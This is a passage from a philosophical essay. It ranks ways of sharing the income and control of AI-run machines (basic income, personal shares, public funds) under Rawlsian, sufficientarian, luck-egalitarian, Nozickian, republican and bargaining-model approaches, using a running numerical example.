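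Personal shares and a public fund are harder to rank. Under HIGH, both take the majority away from the original owners, but under MIDDLE only the fund could stop them from winning every vote. Universal basic capital therefore does well on this test only if people receive enough of the capital, with voting rights, and some rule prevents ownership from becoming concentrated again.

A public fund needs voting shares too. Rawls also requires economic power under socialism to be dispersed, which it would not be if a single board cast 80% of all votes. The board's political allies could use the machines to stay in office, which would also violate the fair value of political liberties. Several competing funds with separately elected boards would fit his description better.

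The workers' vote in Rawls's sketch of liberal socialism is also a poor guide to AI companies, since a fully automated firm has no workers to elect its managers. Someone else would have to vote, such as citizens or the people who depend on the firm's services. O'Neill makes a related criticism that applies even to firms with workers, which is that voting inside a company does not stop it from dominating a market. Giving each of the few engineers at an AI monopoly a vote would therefore not end the monopoly.

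### Acting before the machines take over

Supplying capital and skills in advance, rather than correcting incomes afterwards, is now often called predistribution. Huang and Manning apply the idea to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They fear that once a few owners control an AI economy, citizens will lack the power to make those owners pay for a UBI. They therefore want to spread access to computing power, AI tools, training and shares beforehand. Their main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans. They also imagine a trucking company giving up some of its shares in return for approval to run driverless lorries, with some of those shares going to the drivers it replaces.

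The GI Bill trained people when employers needed workers. Training is much less promising if AI will soon do nearly all valuable work, so the precedent supports grants of capital better than it supports classes in using AI. Huang and Manning also say that predistribution avoids the political resistance that large transfers face. That seems doubtful, since owners can resist giving up shares just as they resist taxes. But acting early could help if owners have less to lose now and workers can still strike.

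Their contrast between dependents living on a UBI and participants who own capital is too sharp. A person who receives dividends and never votes takes no more part in running the economy than a person who receives cash. They concede that an early UBI could count as predistribution, because people might use it to invest or learn. They also claim that Rawls judged property-owning democracy superior to every other system he considered, including socialist ones, but he left open the choice between it and liberal socialism.

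*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's principles to AI systems themselves. These principles govern what Rawls calls the basic structure, the main institutions that shape people's prospects. Gabriel argues that AI has become part of this structure because courts, welfare offices and lenders use it to decide who gets bail, benefits or credit. Under the difference principle, such a system would have to help the worst-off people as much as any alternative design could, not just leave them better off than before.

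Gabriel concludes that letting companies build what they like and redistributing the money later isn't enough, partly because a cash transfer can't repair the damage a badly designed system does to people's self-respect. He also argues that AI systems in major public institutions need a justification that citizens can examine and accept, and that a company's private goals can't provide one. This gives citizens a claim to some control over AI, but they could exercise that control through regulation and consultation without owning anything. Gabriel's argument therefore supports public rules for the design of AI more directly than it supports distributing ownership of AI companies.

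### Public ownership, private shares or a mixture?

Edmundson argues that Rawls should have chosen liberal socialism. Wealth tends to turn into political power, which Edmundson calls "the fact of domination". Rawls's remedies include public money for political parties and limits on private political spending. But rich owners can influence the legislature that has to pass these laws, and may weaken them before they take effect. Edmundson concludes that the constitution should settle the matter, and that careful drafters wouldn't risk allowing private ownership of the economy's "commanding heights". Small businesses would stay in private hands. In an AI economy, large data centres and power plants would probably count as commanding heights. Even the public fund under HIGH would then fall short, because 10 people would still own a fifth of the machines.

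The argument exposes a real weakness in Rawls's remedies, but state ownership creates a similar risk, because whoever governs could direct the machines on which voters and opposition parties depend. Edmundson doesn't equate public ownership with central control, and points to a scheme by the economist John Roemer in which firms still seek profits in markets and pay their net earnings to everyone. Such a scheme reduces the risk, but someone must still appoint and supervise the people in charge. Rawls insists that a fair comparison sets actual socialism against actual property-owning democracy. Neither has existed in the form he describes, let alone with transformative AI, so Edmundson's claim that public ownership is safer is hard to establish.

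The philosopher Alan Thomas reaches the opposite conclusion. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he ranks property-owning democracy above both liberal socialism and idealised welfare states. Edmundson reports that Thomas agrees the constitution must secure fair value, but stresses that citizens need a republican ethos, a habit of guarding their equal standing. One advantage of private shares over state ownership is that a party that wins an election doesn't thereby gain control of every machine.

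O'Neill doubts that the choice between these two systems is the most important one. Ownership and control of productive capacity are separate, and a society can arrange each differently in different parts of the economy. A city might own its power grid, while individuals own shares in robot factories and a public body sets rules for the largest AI models. O'Neill suggests that if control is spread widely enough, it may hardly matter who holds legal title. The distinction is useful for AI, where companies such as Meta already control computers in buildings they mostly don't own. But title can matter in a crisis, because an owner who has lent out control may be able to take it back.

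Kevin Vallier rejects the whole programme and defends a Rawlsian welfare state. Edmundson cites his objection that keeping private holdings equal would need so many restrictions on sales, loans and gifts that the officials enforcing them would threaten political equality. This objection is powerful against a plan to keep everyone's shares exactly equal, but weaker against one that only prevents very large concentrations, because such a plan could rely on Meade's inheritance tax and a cap on holdings. Vallier also criticises liberal socialism, but O'Neill replies that his main criticisms wrongly assume detailed central planning. Rawls's version keeps markets and free choice of occupation.

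### What if most people contribute nothing?

Rawls describes society as a system of cooperation in which everyone does their part. Freeman accordingly says the difference principle divides income, wealth and economic powers among people who "do their fair share" in producing them. If machines do nearly all the work, most people may produce nothing. Does the principle still apply to them?

Rawls considered a smaller version of this problem, in which some people choose to surf all day off Malibu while others work. He suggested adding leisure to the list of primary goods. If the standard working day is eight hours, a surfer has eight more hours of leisure than a worker, and Rawls would count these as equal to everything the least advantaged full-time worker receives. The surfer then has no claim to public support. But Rawls adds that a society that counts leisure this way must make sure people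 can find useful work.

That condition suggests that people whom AI has replaced shouldn't be treated as refusing to do their part, because no paid work is available to them. If the standard working day fell to zero, nobody would have more leisure than the standard, so there would be no extra hours to count against anyone. Many people would still contribute outside the market. Rawls calls raising children "socially necessary labor", and a democracy needs citizens who keep informed and uphold its laws.

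In the running example, the 10 owners don't work either. They save and invest, and Rawls's principles allow their higher incomes only if this helps the other 90 people more than any alternative would. If a public fund could invest equally well, the owners would lose this justification. They also couldn't claim a basic right to the machines, because Rawls's basic liberties include the right to hold personal property but not the right to own productive assets.

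A harder case is a mixed economy in which a few hundred engineers still do essential work and everyone else lives on what the machines produce. The engineers might object that they contribute and the others don't. Rawls would answer that nobody deserves their natural talents, and that institutions should let people profit from them only in ways that benefit everyone. This answer doesn't require the others to have produced anything, but it moves away from the idea of a fair exchange between contributors.

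Rawls thought it obvious that we have duties to people with severe disabilities, but didn't know whether his principles could cover them. If people replaced by AI belonged in the same category, his theory would leave open what justice requires for most of the population. The surfing example suggests a better interpretation, in which people qualify by being willing to do a fair share of whatever work society needs from them. This goes beyond what Rawls wrote, though, because he never considered a society that needed almost no work.

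### Does mutual benefit favour the least advantaged?

Reciprocity can also mean that everyone benefits compared with some fair starting point. Rawls starts from an equal division because he refuses to let bargaining power determine what is just. We can apply this to the running example by adding a fourth option, EQUAL, under which the society shares all income, output falls to 400 units and everyone receives 4.

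Rawls imagines starting from an equal division and moving step by step towards greater inequality. Moving from EQUAL to HIGH benefits everyone, since non-owners rise to 5.6 units and owners to 19.6. Moving from HIGH to MIDDLE would give the owners more but leave each non-owner with 0.6 units less. Rawls would stop at HIGH because he rejects gains made at the expense of the people who have least.

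Otsuka (2025) objects in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that nothing justifies taking the steps in this order. The options are different tax policies, and a society can compare any two of them directly. MIDDLE also gives everyone more than EQUAL does. If the society considered MIDDLE first, each owner would lose 35.4 units in the move from there to HIGH, and the owners could complain that they were losing out for someone else's gain. Mutual benefit rules out LOW, which gives non-owners only 2.4 units, but it doesn't settle the choice between MIDDLE and HIGH.

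The objection succeeds against this argument of Rawls's, and it strengthens what he considered the main rival to the difference principle, which is to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This rival selects LOW if the minimum is 2 units, MIDDLE if it is 3, and HIGH if it is 5.5. The result therefore depends mostly on where the minimum is set.

Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but bases the defence on whether particular people are worse off than they could have been. Under MIDDLE, for instance, a non-owner has 5 units and could have had 5.6. An owner under HIGH is also worse off than under MIDDLE, but still has three and a half times as much as the non-owner. These comparisons don't depend on who produced the income, so they may suit an automated economy better than an appeal to shared work. Otsuka, however, follows Rawls in describing the gains as products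 of cooperative labour.

Freeman thinks the difference principle forbids inequalities that could be reduced to the benefit of the least advantaged, but does not require the highest possible minimum, as is commonly held. He lets a society stop short of the maximum for good reasons, such as protecting the environment or a sense of community. On this view EQUAL and HIGH are both just, while MIDDLE and LOW are not. A society could therefore limit the building of data centres without injustice, even if more of them would eventually raise the lowest incomes. Rawls's denial that justice requires endless growth supports Freeman, although Rawls also wrote in places of maximising the prospects of the least advantaged.

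### Choosing behind a veil in the laboratory

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested which principles people choose when they don't know their own position. In experiments described in their book *Choosing Justice* (1992), they put students in Canada, Poland and the United States into groups of five and taught them several principles for distributing income. A group could choose to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

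Each group discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then chose a distribution that fitted the group's principle, assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. Of 81 groups, 63 chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, and seven chose to limit the gap. Only one chose to maximise the lowest income.

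These results are good evidence that people who don't know their own position want protection from poverty but will accept some inequality above that level. They count against the claim that most people would choose income maximin behind a veil. They are much weaker evidence about the difference principle itself. The students divided small sums in one session, while Rawls's veil concerns whole lives, and people may take risks with an afternoon's pay that they wouldn't take with their children's prospects. Rawls also treats the people behind his veil as artificial figures who help us reason about fairness, so real people's choices can't settle what those figures would agree to.

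The experiments also covered only income, so no group could choose between a society in which 10 people owned all the machines and one in which everybody owned some. Rawls admits that his case for the difference principle is less decisive than his case for the basic liberties, and he allows a property-owning democracy or liberal socialism to use some other principle of mutual benefit instead. A society that followed the students and guaranteed a minimum income could therefore drop the difference principle and still have his main reason for refusing to let a few people own the machines, because that reason is based on the fair value of the political liberties.

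## Ranking by rival theories of justice

Rawls's rivals disagree with him about more than how much priority to give the poor. Some judge a society by how people came to own things, or by whether anyone has power over anyone else, so they can rank one arrangement above another even when each person's income is the same under both.

### Enough for everyone

Sufficientarians care only about the guaranteed minimum that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's student groups chose, not about the average above it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its best-known defence in 1987. He held that everyone should have enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter morally that some had more than others.

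Suppose each person in the running example needs 5 units a year. LOW fails the sufficientarian test because it leaves each non-owner with 2.4. MIDDLE and HIGH both pass, so a sufficientarian has no reason of justice to prefer either, although an owner has 11 times a non-owner's income under MIDDLE and only 3.5 times under HIGH. If each person needed 6 units, all three options would fail, because only the 10 owners would have enough under any of them. A sufficientarian could still rank the options by total shortfall, which is 324 units under LOW, 90 under MIDDLE and 36 under HIGH.

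Control of the machines matters on this view only if it protects the floor. Under MIDDLE, any cut to the payment would put 90 people below 5 units, so personal shares or a public fund might be safer than a UBI if the owners could lobby to cut it. But if output fell by a fifth in a bad year, a non-owner's share dividends would fall from 5 units to 4, whereas a government could borrow to keep a UBI at 5. Someone who cares only about the floor might therefore prefer a steady payment to a say over the machines.

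Sufficiency looks least attractive if AI makes a society very rich. Output could grow a hundredfold while the payment stayed at 5 units, and a sufficientarian would not object. Sufficientarians can reply that people need more to take part in ordinary life as their society gets richer. That is plausible, but a floor that rises as fast as average income is hard to distinguish from a limit on inequality.

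### Luck in owning AI shares

Luck egalitarians hold that nobody should be worse off than others because of circumstances beyond their control, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* puts it. They accept inequalities that come from people's choices. Someone who inherited shares in a chipmaker just before the AI boom got rich by luck. A person who chose to buy them also needed money to invest and had to be right about something few people could predict.

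If the 10 owners in the running example inherited their capital, a luck egalitarian who cared about nothing else would choose EQUAL, under which everyone has 4 units, even though everyone would have more under HIGH. Many luck egalitarians avoid this result by also caring how well off people are. Suppose instead that all 100 people once had the same savings, and that 10 bought machines while 90 spent theirs on holidays. The inequality would then come from choices, and even LOW might be just. Actual ownership is closer to the first case. The poorest half of Americans own very few shares, and many of them never had the savings to invest.

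*Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (Parr, 2022) proposes basing policy on people's attitudes to the risk that automation will leave them without work. This "insurance argument" doesn't require the state to decide whether paid work is good for people. In the running example, we could ask what someone would choose if they had a 90% chance of being a non-owner and a 10% chance of being an owner. The calculation is the same as in Atkinson's formula, except that *ε* measures dislike of risk. A cautious person with *ε* above 1 would choose HIGH, while a somewhat bolder person would choose MIDDLE.

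Whether control counts depends on what luck egalitarians want to equalise. If they want to equalise income, taxes and cash payments are enough. If they want to equalise opportunities, a grant of capital to every young adult does better than a UBI, because people start with the same assets and their own choices then affect how much they have. The grant has to be repeated for each generation, or the children of people who sold their shares will start with nothing. If deciding what machines do is itself an advantage, control counts, because being born without any say is bad luck in the same way as being born without money.

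### Nozick: just ownership settles income and control

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick rejects choosing between distributions at all. In his view, people are entitled to what they acquired justly from nature, received through voluntary transfers or got back after an earlier injustice. If everyone is entitled to what they have, the distribution is just, however unequal it is.

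Nozick, like Rawls, starts from the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. I can reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because I get the gain. But if I lose so that you can gain more, your gain doesn't compensate me. Rawls concludes that people should live under rules they would all accept in a fair situation. Nozick concludes that nobody may impose losses on one person to benefit others, and that the state may only protect life, liberty, property and contracts.

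If the 10 owners acquired their machines justly, LOW, MIDDLE and HIGH are therefore all unjust when the society imposes them, whether by taxing the owners' income or by taking their shares. Philanthropy and a windfall clause are acceptable because the owners agree to them. Control counts, but only as part of what the owners already have. Their right to decide what the machines do is as strong as their right to the income, and nobody else has a claim to either.

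Without some limit, this theory would allow 10 people to own every machine, field and power station while the other 90 starved. Nozick accepts a limit based on John Locke's condition that people who take things from nature should leave "enough and as good" for others. Under Nozick's weaker version, the Lockean proviso, nobody can gain a permanent right to an unowned thing if others become worse off because they can no longer use it, unless the new owner compensates them. The limit still applies after the thing is sold. Nobody may take or buy all the drinkable water in the world, and the owner of the last water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up through no fault of his.

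Nozick contrasts the water hole with a new drug that a medical researcher makes from easily available chemicals. The researcher may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it. An AI model is more like the drug, while the land, minerals and energy that data centres use are more like the water. Nozick would also limit how long patents last, since someone else would probably have invented the same thing later. Rival companies have often built comparable AI models within months of one another, so this reasoning would justify only brief exclusive rights to a model.

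Losing a job to AI does not breach Nozick's proviso, because he excludes losses caused by competition. Justice Everywhere's *Intellectual Property and the Problem of Disruptive Innovations* disagrees, arguing from Locke's original wording that an invention that puts people out of work doesn't leave them enough and as good, so its owner must compensate them or give up the claim to own it. Nozick's exclusion is reasonable when people can find other work or live off the land, but much harder to accept when nobody will hire them and the same few people own the land.

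How much the owners owe depends on what non-owners would have had otherwise, and Nozick admits that this baseline needs more investigation. Suppose each non-owner could get 1 unit a year by farming land that nobody owned. If the owners have taken all the land, they owe each non-owner 1 unit, which is less than LOW pays. If the baseline is instead the 4 units that each non-owner had before AI in an earlier variation, the owners owe more than LOW pays but less than MIDDLE pays. Nozick compares life under private property with a much less productive life without it, so his baseline is closer to 1 unit.

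Even a small debt is a problem for a minimal state. Blincoe argues in *Libertarian Papers* that Nozick must either accept taxes that guarantee poor people a compensatory level of welfare or admit that his theory can't satisfy its own proviso. Nozick expected that free markets would never breach the proviso in practice. Transformative AI would make that optimism much harder to defend, because one benefit he credits to private property is that unpopular people can seek work from many employers, which doesn't help them when employers don't need workers.

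The proviso might also require giving non-owners some control of capital. In *The Problem of Property* (2024), Karl Widerquist asks whether owners can meet it with compensation or must leave people actual resources, and whether the test should be people's standard of living or their ability to function independently. Owners can pay cash and keep every machine if a decent standard of living is enough, but if people must be able to function independently, a payment that someone else can stop may not be enough.

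Nozick's arguments also allow one form of equal sharing. Mack (2026), in *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, cites the philosopher Hillel Steiner's point that they work only against continuously enforcing a pattern of distribution, and do not rule out dividing natural resources among everyone once, at the start. They would therefore allow each person to receive an equal share of land, minerals and satellite orbits and then trade freely, but not a yearly correction to keep the shares equal.

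### Who owns what AI learned from?

Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves, but believe everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. Their predecessor Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that landowners owed compensation to everyone they had shut out of the land, and proposed a capital grant for each person at 21. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs extends this idea to technology and well-paid jobs. He regards the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using what everyone inherited.

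Furendal applies the same reasoning to the data that AI companies use for training. Individual licences could compensate an artist whose pictures a company copied, but they don't work well for ordinary users. One person's data is worth very little on its own, and most people who sell theirs through specialised companies can earn only $5 to $15 a month. People also gave their data away before they knew what it was for. Programmers had been answering one another's questions on Stack Overflow since 2008, and complained when it sold AI developers access to their answers. The company pointed to a clause in its terms of service. Furendal concludes that it makes more sense to treat the data as a commons, built up over generations, which AI companies have enclosed as landowners once enclosed shared fields.

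A critic can reply that data isn't like a field, because copying a website leaves it available to everyone else. AI companies would be more like the builders of a hydroelectric plant, who own the electricity but let the water flow on to the next plant. Furendal answers that the first companies used the best human writing when it was cheap and plentiful, and that AI-generated text may spoil the web as a source for their successors. This answer looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI has kept improving quickly. A better answer is that people can owe something for a benefit even if nobody lost by providing it. But then everyone who has learned from a library owes something too. Van Parijs would accept that conclusion, but anyone who thinks AI companies owe a special debt needs a further argument.

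It is also unclear how much AI companies owe. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) lists workers, users, public research, energy infrastructure and affected communities in many countries among the contributors to AI's value. A longer list strengthens the case for sharing widely but makes it harder to say what fraction of income the contributors should receive. The argument rules out sharing nothing, but it gives no basis for ranking LOW against HIGH.

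Davis proposes a different source of common property in *How to Pay for a Post-Work World*. When automation leaves people permanently unemployed, firms no longer have to pay them or anyone like them. Davis calls the money this saves the "displacement gain", as distinct from the profit that comes from producing more with the same workers. He argues that it belongs to everyone equally, rather than to the firms or the people who still have jobs. He thinks it should fund basic incomes, with larger payments for people who lost their work, because they bore more of the burden of creating the gain.

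If the 90 non-owners each used to earn 4 units in wages, the displacement gain in the running example is 360 units. LOW shares 240 units, MIDDLE 500 and HIGH 560, so Davis's claim would justify more sharing than LOW but less than MIDDLE. An owner could object that nobody thinks a family that stops using taxis owes the drivers the fares it saves. Competition may also pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, leaving firms with no savings to share. Davis's claim is therefore most useful where firms face little competition and keep what they save. Even then, it supports a claim to income but not to control over the machines.

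### Furendal's case from democracy

Furendal sees one political advantage in paying people through shares instead of taxes. Recipients look like owners collecting dividends rather than dependants living on other people's earnings, and the payments look less like expropriation. This may help win votes, but existing shareholders have little reason to find it persuasive, because a law that makes companies issue new shares to the public takes value from them just as a tax does.

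Furendal's strongest argument for collective ownership is that private ownership threatens democracy. Private owners can lobby for weaker rules, or make some choices so expensive that governments never seriously consider them. For example, a government may not set the tax rate its voters want if companies would respond by moving abroad. Sending everyone a payment does not remove this power, and regulation may not either, because powerful companies can weaken the regulations.

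This argument treats control as a means, so a better means could defeat it. Suppose competition law split the largest AI companies into 50 firms, none of them big enough to threaten a government. Collective ownership would then be less necessary, even if the firms' owners stayed rich. Furendal also considers an argument that doesn't depend on threats. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that if democracy is right for governing states, it is right for governing companies. Someone who accepts this would want the public to have a say in AI companies even if the companies never lobbied anyone. But voters already influence companies through the law, and Dahl's comparison doesn't show why voters also need to own them.

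### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Suppose 10 people own every machine and have given everyone else a generous income for 50 years. Republicans, in the sense that the philosopher Philip Pettit has revived, would still object. They think a person is unfree when someone else could interfere in their life at will, even if that person never does. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may live comfortably but has to hope the master stays kind.

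Socialists have made a similar complaint about employment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways in which workers depend on people who own the means of production. Workers must accept the jobs that owners offer, follow orders at work, and live under laws that owners influence through the media, party funding and threats to invest elsewhere. Transformative AI would mostly end the first two, because owners would no longer need workers. It would also end exploitation as socialists usually define it, which is benefiting unfairly from someone's work. But people who can't work have less to bargain with, so owners could gain much more influence over the laws.

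Philanthropy does badly on this view however much it pays. A UBI does better, because citizens have a legal right to the money and jointly elect the legislature that could cancel it. Personal shares do better still if they pay enough, because their holders can then live on the income without asking anyone.

A UBI that nobody could ever stop would remove republicans' complaint about the payments, but they could still object that 10 people decide what the machines make, who may use them and which towns keep their power supply. Control therefore counts in itself for republicans. They require limits on what anyone can do to other people without having to answer for it, not that everyone have equal control.

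This makes control hard to divide up like other goods. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) discusses the political theorist Iris Marion Young's argument that goods such as respect are social relationships, not things people can hold in portions. Young said the same of power. Her point explains why knowing that each non-owner has half a percent of the votes under MIDDLE is little help in judging whether the 10 original owners can outvote everyone else.

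### Can the state dominate too?

Under state ownership, people might have one master, the state, instead of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "statism", as opposed to socialism, for a system in which the state controls the economy but the people don't control the state. Its main example of the harm this can do is the Soviet Union, where a single party controlled both the government and production and violated civil and political liberties.

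The danger would be greater in a fully automated economy. Soviet planners still needed people to work, but a government that owned every machine would need very little from its citizens, who would depend on it for all their food.

A republican should therefore ask how easily an official could cut off a particular person, such as a journalist. The official might be able to stop payments from a UBI or a public fund just by deleting a name from a list, unless the courts intervened, but would have to seize the journalist's property to take away personal shares. But a large private owner could punish the journalist too, for example by refusing to sell them computing power. Republicans have reason to want several sources of income under separate control, with courts that can protect each one.

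### Roemer's coupon economy

Roemer (1996), in *Equal Shares*, describes a way to spread ownership without relying on a few capitalists or on state ownership of firms. In his economy, people use ordinary money for everyday goods and coupons to buy shares in companies. When they reach adulthood, the state gives them coupons worth an equal part of the economy's productive property. The shares they buy pay dividends in ordinary money and carry votes for at least some of a company's directors.

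People may not give away their shares or coupons, or sell them for ordinary money. They can sell shares only for coupons, which they can use to buy other shares. When they die, their shares and coupons go back to the state, which passes them on to the next generation. Rich people therefore can't use their money to buy out poor people, and someone who invests their coupons well can't leave the resulting shares to their children.

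The running example shows why the ban matters. When HIGH consists of ordinary personal shares, the original owners have 28% of the votes and each of the other 90 people has 0.8%. If 28 of those 90 sold their shares to the original owners, the owners would regain a majority. Each seller might have a good reason, such as a medical bill, but together their sales would end the majority held by the 90. Coupons prevent this, though they also remove some of the independence that Meade wanted property to provide.

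Companies in this economy can't raise ordinary money by selling shares, so they borrow from state banks or exchange coupons for money from the state. The government can also steer investment towards particular industries by charging different interest rates. In the running example, output would then depend more on how well the state banks invest than on how much of the return the owners keep. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues that the incentives would be perverse for firms, shareholders and officials. Bactra Review's *A Future for Socialism*, a review of the book in which Roemer first set out the scheme at length, points out that it would be hard to stop people from turning coupons into cash indirectly. For instance, a company might sell its machines and pay the proceeds to its shareholders as one enormous dividend.

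Roemer designed the coupon scheme for an economy in which people also earn wages. If dividends were almost their only income, someone who chose the wrong companies could lose nearly all of it. A coupon economy with transformative AI would also need either a guaranteed minimum or a rule that people hold coupons in broad funds.

Roemer treats ownership as a means to equality. In *Harnessing the Market*, Gray quotes his view that socialism is "a kind of egalitarianism" rather than a particular form of property, and complains that this makes Roemer's socialism indistinguishable from the liberalism of philosophers such as Rawls. Other socialists object that coupons leave managers in charge of workers, but this matters much less when there are hardly any workers. Roemer's scheme may therefore suit an automated economy better than the one he designed it for, as long as the state banks are accountable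 to the public.

### Do people pay to keep a decision?

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz tested whether people value making a decision apart from what they gain by it. They paired each participant acting as a "principal" with another acting as an "agent". The principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to the agent. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. Both people's earnings depended on the result, and each earned the most from a different project.

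Each principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to promise before she would hand over the decision. At that level, she should have found keeping the decision and handing it over equally good. Each option was also a lottery, with set chances of set payments. The experimenters later offered her the same two lotteries without any decision to keep or hand over, and asked what guaranteed sum she considered as good as each one.

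If principals cared only about the payments, the two sums would match. On average, the lottery from handing over the decision was worth about 17% more to them than the lottery from keeping it. They had turned down better lotteries to stay in charge, and most participants showed some preference for doing so. An ordinary dislike of risk can't easily explain the gap, because the method compares each person's choices with her own valuations of the same lotteries.

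Under maximin, MIDDLE with personal shares beats HIGH with a UBI only if half a percent of the votes is worth more than 12% of a non-owner's income. The 17% figure doesn't establish this, because it is the value of making a whole decision alone, as a fraction of what that decision was worth. If the value of a say is proportional to a person's share of the votes, half a percent of the votes would be worth less than 0.1% of what is at stake. It may not be proportional, since people may value being included even when their vote changes nothing, but the experiment didn't test this. The participants were also playing for modest sums in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to decisions about how they live.

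The result gives even less support to the republican view, which objects to being in the agent's position. The principals were paying to keep a decision that also affected the agent's earnings, and owners of AI companies might pay a great deal for the same privilege.

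## Ranking by bargaining models

The people who control the machines may have to agree to an arrangement before a society can adopt it, but theories of justice compare arrangements as if the society could simply pick one. Bargaining models describe the deal two sides would reach if either could refuse. That deal depends on each side's fallback, which is what it would have without an agreement. The two fallbacks together are called the disagreement point.

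### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from a deal. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured those preferences by utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person likes better and reflects which gambles the person would accept. Its units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature.

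Nash required the deal to meet these conditions, or axioms:

- The two people never settle on a deal if another would make both better off.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a deal from a long list, they would still choose it from a shorter list that includes it. This axiom is called independence.
- Measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.

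Only one rule satisfies them all. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two people's utilities from a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities without one, they choose the deal that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

To prove this, Nash rescales the utilities so that the deal with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first deal would have a higher product. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which the best equal deal gives each person a gain of 1. That deal is the solution for the larger set by the first two axioms, and for the smaller set by independence.

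When both sides care only about money and can divide it freely, the rule gives each side its fallback plus half the surplus, which is the total minus both fallbacks.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule

Independence is the most disputed axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) replaced it with monotonicity. Under this axiom, if new possibilities raise the most one side can get for any given gain to the other, that side shouldn't end up with less. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies independence along with the other standard axioms, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity along with them.

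The choice can matter when AI improves. In an invented example, a society can run its economy in three ways, and both sides get nothing if they disagree:

| Way of running the economy (invented figures) | Owners get | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 750 | 750 |
| C, before AI improves | 1,000 | 0 |
| C, after AI improves | 1,000 | 700 |

The society can also divide the year between these options. At first, both rules select B. After AI improves, no option is worse for anyone, but Nash's rule now selects C because 1,000 × 700 is more than 750 × 750, so everyone else gets 50 units less than before. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires equal gains because each side could get at most 1,000 units. Using C for about 77% of the year and A for the rest gives each side about 769 units.

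The two rules agree whenever the sides divide a fixed sum without restrictions, because each side can then hope for the whole surplus.

### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose the 10 owners and the other 90 people in the running example bargain over 1,000 units, the output under MIDDLE, and each group negotiates as one. Either rule gives these results:

| Situation (invented figures) | Owners' fallback | Others' fallback | Owners get | Others get |
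|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production needs workers | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Machines need no workers; owners control them all | 900 | 0 | 950 | 50 |
| As above, but the others have a right to half the income | 900 | 0 | 950 | 50 |
| As above, but the others can switch off half the machines | 450 | 0 | 725 | 275 |
| Machines need no workers; each side controls half | 450 | 450 | 500 | 500 |

When production needs workers, a strike hurts both sides, and they share a surplus of 600. Once the machines run by themselves, the owners can produce 900 units without a deal. They would spend the remaining 100 on guarding their machines, so the cooperation of the other 90 people is worth only 100 to them. Splitting that 100 gives each of the 90 about 0.6 units, compared with 5 under MIDDLE. If the 90 control half the machines, they get 500 in total again, even though output, technology and the bargaining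 rule have not changed.

A right to half the income helps the others only if somebody can enforce it, because otherwise the owners can stop paying if the talks fail. Suppose both sides expect a one-in-three chance that a court would make the owners hand over 450 of their 900 units. The owners' fallback is then 750 on average and the others' is 150, and the others get 200 in the bargain. A UBI backed by reliable courts can therefore be worth a lot.

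The power to switch machines off, which Trammell and Ho imagined giving to citizens, is worth less than the power to run them. It reduces what the owners would get if talks fail to 450 units, but the others would then have nothing to live on. With a deal, the others get 275 units, compared with 500 if they could also use the machines themselves.

The effect of personal shares depends on whether they let people control machines. Under MIDDLE, the 90 non-owners would receive 45% of the capital. If they received it as separate machines they could run, their fallback would be 405 units and they would get 455, close to the 450 they are meant to get under MIDDLE. But if the shares were votes in a single company, the original owners would have 55% of the votes and could direct every machine. Unless courts protected minority shareholders, the other 90 would have a fallback of zero and would again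 get only 50.

Poverty can weaken a bargainer further. The table assumes that both sides value each extra unit of income equally, however much they already have. Suppose the others' utility is the square root of their income, while the owners' utility equals their income. If the owners' fallback is 900 and the others' is zero, Nash's rule maximises (100 − *z*)√*z*, where *z* is what the others get. The maximum is at a *z* of about 33, so the others lose a third of their 50 units because they are more anxious to avoid ending up with nothing. A welfare function has the opposite effect, since it gives extra weight to people who need the money more.

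These numbers are fragile predictions. Ninety people may fail to negotiate as one, and the owners could then buy the cooperation of a few of them cheaply. Nash also limited his model to cases in which neither person can harm the other without consent, so it doesn't cover riots or sabotage. It also doesn't explain why rich countries already support people who could never have stopped production. The model is more reliable about the direction of change. If the law and people's goodwill stay the same, a group that loses control of something the other side needs can expect to get less.

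### Why control matters when contracts have gaps

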